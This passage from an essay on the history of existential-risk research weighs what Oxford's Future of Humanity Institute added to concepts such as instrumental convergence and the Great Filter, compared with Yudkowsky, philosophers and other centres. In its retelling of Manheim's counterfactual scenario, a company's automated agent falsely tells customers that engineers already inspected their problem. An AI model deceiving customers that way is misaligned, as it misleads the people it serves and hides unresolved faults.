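The citations show that these were not three independent discoveries. Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for discussing the ideas with him, and had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference in September 2007. Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and wrote that the underlying idea was the same. He also quoted Yudkowsky, but on a different point, the mistake of imagining that alien minds would want what humans want.

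A precise version of this idea was public more than four years before Bostrom's paper, so FHI was not needed to produce one. Bostrom added the name, the pairing with orthogonality and a more careful account of the exceptions. The earlier version is good evidence that people around the forums could finish an idea, not just start one. It is weaker evidence about the five concepts, since AI was the subject these people knew best and most wanted to publish on.

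### Hanson's Great Filter

The Great Filter is a clearer example of an idea that reached the field without FHI, because Hanson named it and worked it out seven years before the institute opened. His 1998 essay divided the path from a suitable star to a civilization spreading through space into nine steps, of which humanity has completed all but the last. The steps include the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals.

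Let N be the number of places where life might have started, and let p₁ to p₉ be the chances of passing each step. The expected number of visible civilizations is

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉.

Nobody has seen any, so the number is probably not much larger than one. If N were 10^20, a figure made up for illustration, the nine chances multiplied together would have to be about 10^−20 or less. If the steps humanity has already completed had a combined chance of 10^−17, the chance of completing the rest would be no more than about one in a thousand. If the earlier steps were easier, our prospects would be worse. Hanson therefore thought that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news.

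The term caught on quickly. By July 1999, Yudkowsky was mentioning the "Great Filter Paradox" to the Extropians without explaining it, in the message about the man with the basement lab. FHI's role came later. In 2008 Bostrom wrote a popular article for *Technology Review* explaining why he hoped that nobody would find life on Mars. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, all then at the institute, argued that the puzzle of why we see no aliens depends on using single best guesses for very uncertain numbers. With realistic ranges, there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone because life or intelligence rarely gets started, in which case the absence of aliens would be little evidence about our future.

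Hanson's essay is also evidence that such a concept could spread among the people most interested in it without the help of a university institute. His audience of a few hundred or a few thousand enthusiasts was enough to keep the name in use until better-known outlets took it up.

### Manheim's world without an AI-safety movement

The archives record what people wrote in a world with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In October 2025 David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, imagined a world without their influence on AI. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist. Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and almost everyone regards human-level AI as science fiction.

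Researchers still invent the main techniques, but companies invest in them later. By 2021, cloud companies are quietly selling crude language models as "text-parrot" services. In 2025, a telecoms company's automated agent, under pressure to close complaints quickly, tells customers that engineers have already visited and found nothing wrong. Companies treat such failures as ordinary software faults. When they discover how much better larger models are, they have newer hardware and far more money, so progress is very fast. By 2028, people are handing over control of infrastructure and decisions to systems that almost nobody has studied for dangerous goals.

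Manheim argued against the belief that AI would have developed more slowly and safely if the safety movement had not helped inspire some of the companies building it. In his scenario, AI does develop more slowly, but the delay doesn't help because nobody uses the time to prepare.

One reader thought a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours. AI might be six months to a year behind, with less work on safety. Philosophy students would still have learned about thinking machines, Deep Blue would still have beaten the world chess champion, and films would still have shown robots taking over. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were already predicting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky sped up introductions between founders and investors who would have found other partners anyway.

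Manheim replied that people underestimate how differently things could have gone. He gave the example of solar power, which companies and governments largely neglected for decades after it became technically possible. He also thought that robot rebellion would have remained a theme of fiction without decades of argument about how it might happen. Earlier versions of instrumental convergence partly support him. Ryan's 1977 novel had the plot but no explanation of why so many different goals lead to the same behaviour.

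In a separate discussion about effective altruists, another commenter argued that AI was growing so fast that by 2025 anyone trying to do good on a large scale would have noticed it, even without LessWrong or Bostrom. But the movement's beliefs might have been different. It might have had more people who wanted to speed AI up, or given more money to campaigns to stop it. This seems the most plausible of the replies. Similarly, somebody else would probably have identified existential risk as a subject but defined its scope differently.

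A story like Manheim's can show that AI could arrive later and still be less safe. It can't show how likely that was, as Manheim acknowledged when he wrote that none of it was evidence. Each added event makes a story more vivid but less probable. If ten events must all happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

People often forget this even with money at stake. In a well-known experiment, 125 students could bet on a short sequence of die rolls or on the same sequence with one more roll in front. The longer sequence could win only if the short one also came up, but 65% chose it because it looked more typical of the die. Yudkowsky used the experiment on SL4 to warn against detailed stories about the future, and the warning applies equally to detailed stories about the past.

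Manheim also removed far too much for the story to measure FHI's contribution. FHI could have failed to open while Yudkowsky, Hinton and DeepMind's founders all carried on as before. To estimate what Yudkowsky or Bostrom added, we would need to know how many other people could have recognised the dangers of AI on their own. Another commenter on the story pointed out that this number is unknown, because most of the obvious candidates had probably already come across Yudkowsky's ideas.

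## Academic philosophy and other research centres as sources of the ideas

Moral philosophers were better placed than anyone on the mailing lists to develop the idea of existential risk. They had secure jobs and their own journals, and most of the ethical argument was in print by 1984. Yet apart from Leslie, they did very little to develop the idea before Bostrom. Their neglect suggests that the concept could have stayed undeveloped for much longer without him.

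### Three essays from 1978

In 1978 the philosophers R. I. Sikora and Brian Barry edited *Obligations to Future Generations*, a collection of eleven essays. At least three of them considered whether it would matter if humanity died out.

In *The Futurity Problem*, reprinted in part by the philosophy teaching site God and the Good Life, Gregory Kavka imagined that everyone alive agreed to be sterilized so that they could consume and pollute as much as they liked. This couldn't be unfair to future generations, because there would be none, but Kavka thought that moral people still had reasons to object. Future lives would almost certainly have whatever makes present lives valuable, whether that is pleasure, love or achievement. He also compared humanity to someone choosing between a short, extravagant life and a long one of steadily growing accomplishment. People respect the second choice more,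 and Kavka thought they should prefer a long life for the species too.

In this analogy, the short life is worse because of everything the person could have gone on to do, which is close to Bostrom's idea of lost potential. But Kavka applied the analogy only to extinction, and did not ask what would be lost if humanity survived and stagnated. He was also discussing a deliberate choice, so he did not need to estimate the probability of a disaster or the value of reducing that probability.

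Sikora (1978), *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?*, was the longest of the three essays, at 55 pages. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups it with the work of Kavka, Parfit and Bostrom, because all four base the importance of preventing extinction on the number of good lives still to come.

Jonathan Bennett disagreed, arguing in *On maximizing happiness* (1978) that only the welfare of actual people counts, whether they live now or later. The happiness of people who will never exist gives nobody a reason to create them. Bennett still wanted humanity to continue, because it was in the middle of an exciting story and had important business to finish, but he regarded this as a personal preference, not a principle that should convince others. Forty-five years later, Knutzen tried to turn it into an argument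 in *Unfinished Business* (2023), using science as the main example of a project that extinction would cut short. Knutzen describes Bennett's idea as "largely unexplored".

### Why philosophers left the argument alone

*Problems of Population Theory* (McMahan, 1981), an early review of the 1978 collection, gives some idea of what specialists cared about. McMahan listed the survival of the human race among the subject's main questions, but he found much of Kavka's essay "not sufficiently central" to discuss at length and turned instead to two puzzles about creating people.

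In the Identity Problem, which McMahan took from Parfit, a society adopts a policy that will make life worse in the distant future. The policy also changes when people conceive their children, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. The people who live with its effects can't complain that it made them worse off. The other puzzle, the Asymmetry, is that most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but see little or no duty to have a child who will be happy.

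Both puzzles make it hard to say why extinction would be bad. If only miserable lives give us a reason for or against creating people, it seems better to let humanity die out, even if the future would contain 99 happy lives for every miserable one. Mogensen argues that the Asymmetry does not support this conclusion, but philosophers could hardly estimate how bad extinction would be while they disagreed about whether an extra happy life has any value.

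The subject also began with a different question. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) tried to answer the objection that utilitarians must have as many happy children as possible. Critics of utilitarianism counted the value it placed on additional lives against the theory. Bostrom used the same idea as a premise, though many of them would have considered it the theory's weakest point.

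Philosophers who feared extinction saw nuclear weapons as the more urgent problem. Kavka became known for his work on the ethics of deterrence. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide in 1983. These philosophers wanted to prevent a nuclear war, and didn't need a general theory of disasters for that. They probably had less reason to write about extinction after the Cold War ended.

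Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), offers a further explanation. Beckstead searched the literature in philosophy and economics and found little discussion of how much the far future matters. He thought this was because the question was hard and belonged to no academic field. Philosophers seldom speculate about asteroids or pandemics, and experts on those subjects seldom work on basic questions of ethics. This is a good argument for an institute like FHI, which employed people from several disciplines. But Bostrom had combined the subjects before he had an institute, and Beckstead did so in an ordinary philosophy department.

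### When philosophers became interested again

The dates of the works that philosophers cite offer a rough test of when interest returned. Knutzen, Mogensen and Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* all begin by reviewing explanations of why extinction would be bad. Between them they cite 18 such works. With Knutzen's own article, which Thorstad cites, that makes 19:

| Period | Works cited |
|---|---|
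| 1978–1984 | 4 (Kavka, Sikora, Bennett, Parfit) |
| 1985–2002 | 0 |
| 2003–2011 | 1 (Bostrom) |
| 2012–2023 | 14 |

Authors generally prefer to cite recent work, which would explain the last row but not why these three cite more from 1978 than from all of the 1990s. Some work did appear during the gap. Leslie's book came out in 1996, and James Lenman's 2002 article *On Becoming Extinct* questioned whether it would be worse for humanity to end sooner rather than later. Still, most of the increase clearly came after FHI opened.

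The later work came several years after, however, and not all of it was from FHI's circle. At least five of the 14 later works are by people at FHI, the Global Priorities Institute or the Cambridge centre, but Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, wrote three of the others. The question is no longer marginal, and McMahan himself has since tried to explain his intuition that extinction would be terrible. Roberts (2025) replies to him in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*.

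### Four people who might have got there alone

Jason Matheny is the earliest candidate source. His 2007 paper, *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to wipe out humanity. He worked in health policy at Johns Hopkins University, and health economists routinely calculate what it costs to save a year of life. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion programme might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the population would stay at ten billion for the next million years without an extinction, the programme would save ten billion expected years of life, at $1 each.

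A health economist could have done this without Bostrom's definition, since the asteroid case involves only extinction. But Matheny cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, and in 2008 he wrote *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* with Sandberg and Ćirković, two members of FHI's circle. Without Bostrom, he may well not have taken an interest in the problem.

Beckstead was even less independent. In his dissertation, he cites Bostrom and Parfit, and thanks Bostrom for extensive early comments on key chapters and the whole project. Toby Ord also commented on it. By July 2013, two months after the date on the dissertation, Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI, according to MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013).

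Beckstead nevertheless differed from Bostrom in arguing that people should try to improve humanity's whole "trajectory". Avoiding an existential catastrophe is only the most extreme way to do this. For example, teaching the next generation slightly better values might make every later century slightly better. If humanity is very likely to survive anyway, a permanent improvement of 1% is worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

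He also relied on weaker assumptions than total utilitarianism. He divided history into long periods and assumed that a period with good lives is better than an empty one, that its value doesn't depend on its date or on what happens in other periods, and that the value of a gamble is its expected value. On these assumptions, a very long future is enormously valuable, whatever makes a period go well. William MacAskill, who had read every chapter, later developed a similar priority in *Better Futures* (2025), which is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

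Scheffler, who had no post at FHI, is much better evidence of what philosophers could do without it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that everyone else would die thirty days after they did. He also used the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Scheffler thought that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless to them, and he concluded that the meaning of their own lives depends on strangers who will live after them.

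Scheffler gives a different reason to fear extinction, and it leads to a different concept. As Knutzen explains, Scheffler starts from people's attachment to what they already value and want to preserve. On his account, each generation might be content if human culture never changed again, whereas Bostrom had listed permanent stagnation among the existential disasters. If Scheffler's book had founded the field, researchers might never have put stagnation and extinction in the same category.

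John Broome, who held Oxford's chair in moral philosophy, came closer to Bostrom's reasoning through climate change. In passages that Beckstead quotes, Broome (2008) cited studies that estimated a 5% or greater chance of more than eight degrees of warming if greenhouse gases reached an expected level. He wrote that such warming might cause humanity's collapse or even its extinction, which could be so bad that even a small chance of it would outweigh every other harm from climate change. He considered it urgent to work out how bad it would be. In 2010 he added that nobody could simply assume that extinction would be terrible, because that depended on whether it is good for a person to exist.

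Broome worked in the same faculty as Bostrom and later advised Beckstead, so he was not isolated from FHI's ideas. But he had worked on population ethics for years, and climate economics had given him a separate reason to multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. He would probably have made the argument around 2008 without anyone's help, but someone would still have had to apply it to threats other than climate change.

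### Three other centres

FHI was soon one of several research groups in the field:

| Centre | Opened | Founders | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), United States | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Thresholds beyond which damage to the planet could cause collapse |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Classification by failing systems and how the damage spreads |
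| Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Oxford | 2018 | Hilary Greaves | Strong longtermism; institutional longtermism |

GCRI's founders were risk analysts. In 2014 Baum and the earth-system scientist Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with "planetary boundaries", limits that environmental scientists had proposed for damage to the Earth. They asked how much change human society could absorb before suffering an irreversible loss. GCRI was in contact with FHI, and *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, published by GCRI, records that GCRI hosted an online talk by Beckstead in August 2013.

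CSER began when Price, a philosopher, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear advanced AI after reading Yudkowsky. Rees had published his own book on the century's dangers in 2003. The centre might therefore have opened without FHI, but it would have been much less likely to open without Yudkowsky. It did depend on FHI for some of its staff, including its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed research programmes there.

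In 2018, CSER researchers divided a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system fails, the damage spreads around the world, and people fail to prevent or contain it. If the first has a 10% chance, the second a 50% chance given the first, and the third a 20% chance given both, the overall risk is 1%. Halving any of these chances halves the overall risk, which suggests many ways to reduce a risk without stopping its original cause. Bostrom's working paper on the vulnerable world appeared the same year, so another group was already studying how failures of government could turn a threat into a catastrophe. But the Cambridge scheme is a tool for analysing disasters and does not claim that technology will eventually make one almost certain.

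CSER also answered Kavka's question about whom a voluntary extinction would wrong. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that it would wrong our ancestors, because many of them made sacrifices for posterity that extinction would make less worthwhile. Like Scheffler's argument, this one doesn't require adding up the happiness of people who might exist.

Greaves moved from the philosophy of physics to moral philosophy because she wanted to do more good, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) grew out of the effective altruism movement. GPI's best-known idea, strong longtermism, is roughly that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Greaves and MacAskill defended it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which cites Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022), Barrett and Schmidt argued that the case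 is stronger for institutions than for individuals.

GPI also employed some of the best critics of these arguments. Thorstad points out that a constant high risk would leave humanity only a short future, and *High risk, low reward* adds a further result. If every century is equally valuable, halving this century's risk is worth half the value of one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Academic philosophy does this sort of exact criticism well, but Thorstad's criticism depended on claims Bostrom and Ord had already made.

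All three centres opened after Bostrom had published the first three of his five concepts. They could have replaced FHI as places to continue the work, but their existence doesn't show that anyone would have started it.

### Would another tradition have done better?

Researchers disagree about when the study of existential risk began. Beard and Torres date it from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its development into three overlapping waves. The first drew on transhumanism and utilitarianism. Effective altruism brought a second wave of people and money after 2009, and an emphasis on expected value. The third wave, in the years before 2020, included more environmental scientists and disaster experts, who paid more attention to how societies collapse and less to what humanity might become.

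Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, begin instead with the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and one, Joseph Rotblat, helped start the Pugwash conferences in 1957. Pugwash helped lay the groundwork for treaties restricting nuclear tests (1963), nuclear proliferation (1968) and biological weapons (1972). Rachel Bronson ran the *Bulletin*, which may have influenced the choice of starting point, but the history is a useful reminder that people were reducing the risk of extinction decades before Bostrom defined it. Isaac Asimov had also published a general survey of the dangers, *A Choice of Catastrophes*, in 1979.

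Some critics think the field would have been better if it had grown from these other traditions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own picture of a good future into the study of risks that threaten everybody. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from that picture and to give the public more say. Cremer was at FHI and Kemp at CSER, so FHI could evidently accommodate a severe critic.

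Beard and Torres object on more practical grounds that if researchers say they aim to fill space with enormous numbers of posthumans, most people will find the subject absurd and decline to help. They also cite Karin Kuhlemann, who contrasts "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and hostile AI, with "unsexy" ones, such as soil erosion and overpopulation. Unsexy risks are easy to neglect because they build up slowly and span many academic fields.

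One reply is that the case for preventing extinction does not need those foundations. Beckstead had already weakened the assumptions, and Greaves and MacAskill claim that their conclusion follows from a much broader range of moral views. This reply answers the charge of utilitarianism better than the complaint about who sets the priorities, but it does not answer that charge completely. Owen Clifton, whose recent article Queen's University summarizes, still calls the utilitarian view dominant and points out that a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia.

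A stronger reply is that environmental scientists had been modelling the collapse of industrial society since at least *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, but over the next thirty years they didn't produce a general study of threats to humanity's survival. They had far more money and prestige than Bostrom. Beard and Torres themselves say that the third wave arose partly because the field's earlier growth had attracted people from other disciplines, so the critics' preferred tradition depended to some extent on the one they wanted to replace.

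Unlike the dangers of advanced AI, Kuhlemann's risks also had large research communities, though few of their members thought about extinction. Progress in AI since 2020 has made the early transhumanists' interest in it look much more sensible, although the self-replicating robots at the top of Bostrom's 2002 list remain hypothetical. A field that began with climate and soil would probably have been easier for governments to accept, but slower to take AI seriously.

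### How long the delay might have been

Without Bostrom, philosophers would probably have returned to the ethics of extinction within five to ten years of his 2003 paper. Broome was approaching it by 2008, and Scheffler had published his account by 2013. A field covering all threats to human survival might have taken ten to fifteen years longer to emerge, and Rees was the most likely person to start it.

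Bostrom's full concept would have taken longer. In the 24 years between the 1978 essays and his 2002 paper, no academic philosopher seems to have combined extinction with permanent stagnation and other losses of potential in a single concept. If the chance of someone doing so were a constant 3% a year, a gap that long would have a probability of about 50%, and the expected delay would be about 33 years. The chance would have risen as more people became interested, so twenty years is a fairer guess. Even then, someone who reached the concept from Scheffler's or Broome's work would have had little reason to define it as Bostrom did. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review of the risks, still uses his 2013 wording.

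If FHI alone had been missing, the delay in philosophy would have been much shorter. Matheny and Beckstead could still have read Bostrom's early papers, and Scheffler and Broome had their own reasons to write. Beckstead might have lost a helpful reader and would have needed another job. The vocabulary would have been nearly the same, but fewer researchers would have been paid to refine it. Researchers from climate science and disaster studies might have had more influence over which risks the field studied.

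## What Oxford's name added

Oxford gave FHI's members salaries, time and colleagues, which can help people have ideas. Its name also made it easier for them to reach editors, donors, journalists and officials, which mostly helps ideas spread. MIRI worked on some of the same problems without belonging to a university, so it is a rough comparison.

### Two small institutes, 2008 to 2010

Kaj Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, compared the two on LessWrong to help decide where to donate:

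| | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to October 2009) | $426,000 (2008); $628,000 (2009) |
| Papers counted | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 |
| Citations of those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Lectures and presentations | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |

FHI had also given policy advice to 23 groups or events, including the World Economic Forum and the UK Home Office, while Sotala listed none for MIRI. The staffs were about the same size. MIRI paid three people in both 2008 and 2009, and FHI's research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of that time.

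The ratio of 59 citations to one is weaker evidence for the benefit of belonging to Oxford than it appears, because 39 of the 59 went to a single article by Bostrom and Sandberg on cognitive enhancement. A draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006, so other authors had had years to cite it, and bioethicists were already interested in the subject. The other 21 articles had 20 citations between them, or about one each.

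That is still far better than MIRI's one citation for 15 papers. But MIRI's most important product in those years was probably Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, about a million words written for the web. Sotala thought the essays might have had more impact than all the articles from both institutes. LessWrong had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. One commenter gave the best argument for articles, that other people can cite them and be taken seriously.

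The comparison is therefore decent evidence that working at Oxford led people to write in a form academics could use. It is very weak evidence about the five concepts, because none of the main papers on them appeared in a journal between 2008 and 2010.

### Donors, applicants and colleagues

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed MIRI's staff. He already agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence. But he doubted that MIRI had the right team, because he saw few achievements he would call "impressive" and few prominent people who explicitly endorsed its mission. He suggested that MIRI prove itself with publications, patents or products that would sell. The staff replied that they were already trying to get into academic journals and find more prestigious affiliations.

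An Oxford affiliation would have answered only part of this objection. Karnofsky wanted proof of rare ability, and he thought MIRI's publications were of questionable relevance because they were in philosophy. Some other donors didn't need credentials. The investor Peter Thiel had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that MIRI raised over the previous year. According to MIRI's staff, Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, found nobody, and become a donor.

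MIRI seems to have raised more from private donors than FHI did. FHI received about £231,000 (roughly $355,000) in donations in 2008–09, little more than half of MIRI's income for 2009. One American who commented on Sotala's post was put off donating to FHI because it belonged to a British university, which meant giving through a separate organisation and writing in FHI's name.

Oxford made much more difference to institutional money. Sandberg estimates that between 2005 and 2016, 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and only 20% from private donors. An institute outside the university couldn't have had the Oxford Martin School's money, and would probably have found it harder to get Amlin's.

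The name also attracted applicants. Around 2010, more than 170 people applied for one research fellowship at FHI. The successful candidate worked mainly on the philosophy of mind and soon left for an ordinary philosophy job. FHI may have chosen this candidate partly because its appointment panels included faculty members from outside the institute, who had to be able to understand a new researcher's work. Carl Shulman, then at MIRI, estimated that each two-year post cost about $200,000 and that every two or three hires gave FHI the equivalent of one Sandberg or Ord. On those figures, two years of such a researcher cost $400,000 to $600,000.

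Oxford had given Bostrom useful colleagues even before FHI opened. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he thanks five people for comments, including two moral philosophers at Oxford, Broome and Roger Crisp. If their comments improved the paper, the university deserves some credit for it, but the institute does not. The acknowledgement also weakens the case for Broome as an independent source, because he had commented on Bostrom's argument five years before he published his own.

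### Journals, addresses and citations

If Oxford's name sold the papers, those with FHI's address should have done best. The list of citations in *Nick Bostrom*, a profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, covers all five founding papers and the 2013 revision. It is undated but includes works from 2022, so the last column assumes that the site counted in that year:

| Paper | Journal | Address | Citations | Per year |
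|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks (2002) | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Yale | 351 | 18 |
| Astronomical waste (2003) | *Utilitas* | Oxford, before FHI | 153 | 8 |
| Information hazards (2011) | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* | FHI | 57 | 5 |
| Existential risk, revised (2013) | *Global Policy* | FHI | 323 | 36 |
| Unilateralist's curse (2016) | *Social Epistemology* | FHI | 22 | 4 |
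| Vulnerable world (2019) | *Global Policy* | FHI | 80 | 27 |

Today's totals are higher and depend heavily on what a database includes. In July 2024, for example, Cambridge University Press counted only 102 citations of the astronomical waste paper, fewer than the older list showed. The figures are more useful for ranking the papers than for measuring their influence.

The most cited of the six papers, Bostrom's, had no connection with Oxford. It came out in a transhumanist online journal, and Oxford's archive lists its publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he helped to found in 2004. So neither the journal nor the address can have lent it much prestige. FHI's address was on the two least cited papers and the two with the highest annual citation rates, so it doesn't explain the ranking.

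*Global Policy* published both of the papers with the highest citation rates. Its readers in politics and government, whom a philosophy journal would seldom reach, may have helped raise those rates. But the 2013 paper was about the field's central concept, and by the time the 2019 paper appeared, many more people were working on such risks and could cite it. Six papers are too few to separate these explanations.

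The minor journals probably did very little to spread Bostrom's ideas. His information hazards paper appeared in *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, which comes from a small publisher, Addleton, but most early readers would have found the draft on his website. He also posted the vulnerable world paper there, and a LessWrong post, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, introduced it to that forum. The *Financial Times* covered the working paper before *Global Policy* published it. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)*, had seen no other press coverage.

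A national newspaper would hardly have covered an unknown author's working paper, so reputation must have helped. But Bostrom had written a bestseller by then, and his own name may have counted for as much as Oxford's. The paper also did well among specialists. *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (Ćirković, 2025) calls it "widely cited" and proposes a map of possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance.

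Bostrom could publish in better-known journals. He had articles in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2002 and the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003, both before FHI, and in *Ethics* in 2006. Yet he left a paper on infinite ethics in draft from 2003 until 2011, then published it in another minor journal. He had been an Oxford professor since 2008, and the security of that job may have mattered more to him than the university's prestige, since he could write long, odd papers without worrying about which journal would take them.

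### Parliament, funders and the United Nations

Officials and funders are the people most likely to care whether an idea comes from Oxford. The fullest account of their interest is the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national review that helps decide how much public research money each British university receives. Oxford therefore had a reason to make the impact look as large as possible. The case study states that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached over seven million people. That figure appears to be the sum of 4.8 million views of his TED talk on the TED site and 2.2 million on YouTube, so it counts views of a talk rather than readers or separate viewers. The book's sales of more than 250,000 copies are impressive and are better evidence of its reach.

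The case study credits particular people with particular recommendations:

- The House of Commons science committee called for a standing commission on AI after hearing from Owen Cotton-Barratt in March 2016.
- A House of Lords committee heard Bostrom in October 2017 and received written evidence from FHI. It then recommended more money for doctoral places in AI, and wanted applicants for research grants to show that they had considered how others might misuse their work.
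- A parliamentary group on AI quoted Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on governance, as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue.

These claims vary in strength. Nearly any academic who testified about AI would have welcomed more doctoral places, so that recommendation is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence. The recommendation about misuse is much closer to FHI's special concerns. Dafoe's remark was sensible, but many other people could have made it. According to Oxford's staff list, the university did not employ him until 2018, the year after the group's report.

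Astronomical waste is the only one of the five concepts named in the case study. Open Philanthropy told Oxford by email that the idea had been an important factor in its early thinking about the long-run future, on which it was spending half its money by 2020. It also called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". This account from Open Philanthropy is the best evidence that any of the five papers influenced a large amount of spending, but Bostrom wrote the astronomical waste paper before FHI existed.

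The University of Oxford also reports that Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named *Superintelligence*, written by an Oxford professor and published by Oxford University Press, as one of the reasons he came to see advanced AI as an important risk. He had turned down MIRI's case in 2011 but found related arguments more persuasive five years later. His change of mind had other possible causes besides Oxford's name. AI had improved a great deal in between, the book was more thorough than anything MIRI had published, and his main doubts in 2011 had been about MIRI's team. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to reducing risks from AI, so even a small contribution from Oxford's name would have mattered.

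The United Nations came to the subject mainly through Ord. According to Sandberg, Ord advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. Ord's contribution was a short essay under his own name. Its inclusion is evidence that the editors thought the subject belonged in a major report and went to someone at FHI for it, but not that any government had adopted the concept.

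Boris Johnson's speech to the General Assembly in September 2021 was mostly about climate change. He quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that humanity is just old enough to get itself into serious trouble. This is the clearest example of the influence of Oxford's name, because Johnson named the university and not the institute. But the idea he borrowed, a comparison between humanity and a reckless teenager, is not one of the five concepts.

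Officials also listened to people outside Oxford. In 2021 FHI staff and researchers from Cambridge and elsewhere wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. Rees was already a member of the House of Lords. Without FHI, parliamentary committees and the UN could have found someone respectable to talk to about human extinction, though probably not someone who would have talked about AI as much.

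### What the university cost

Oxford's help came with obligations. In its first 20 months or so, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, which is a lot for a small group. Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's real interests. He quotes an FHI insider who explained that without enough private money they had to "chase academic funding pots", and who worried that donors would then see the irrelevant papers as a reason not to give.

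The clearest example is from 2013 to 2016, when Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers create a shared danger by relying on the same computer models of catastrophes. Sandberg found the problem interesting and thought the work useful, but concedes it wasn't a natural fit. FHI researchers were finishing *Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse at about the same time.

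Hiring was difficult even when FHI had money. Sandberg reports that the institute could hardly ever appoint senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered the money, but that accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers.

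The faculty also valued different things from FHI. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers' "currency" was frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the faculty's standard, a typology of information hazards in a minor journal counted for very little. Yet Oxford submitted its case study of FHI's work under philosophy, presenting the work as proof of the subject's public value at about the time the faculty was freezing the institute's hiring.

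FHI was partly to blame for its troubles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that the institute put too little effort into university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand.

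The institute was also without its director from January to August 2023, because Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated an email about race that he had written in 1996 and had just publicly repudiated. The university concluded that he did not hold racist views. An independent organisation might have suspended him too, so it would be unfair to blame his absence entirely on the institute's ties to Oxford.

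Almost all the worst difficulties came after 2019, by which time Bostrom had published the last of the five papers. They can't have reduced his contribution to these concepts, though they may have prevented others. The earlier drawbacks are harder to judge. Research on enhancement and insurance took time, but it also paid people who spent part of their week discussing extinction.

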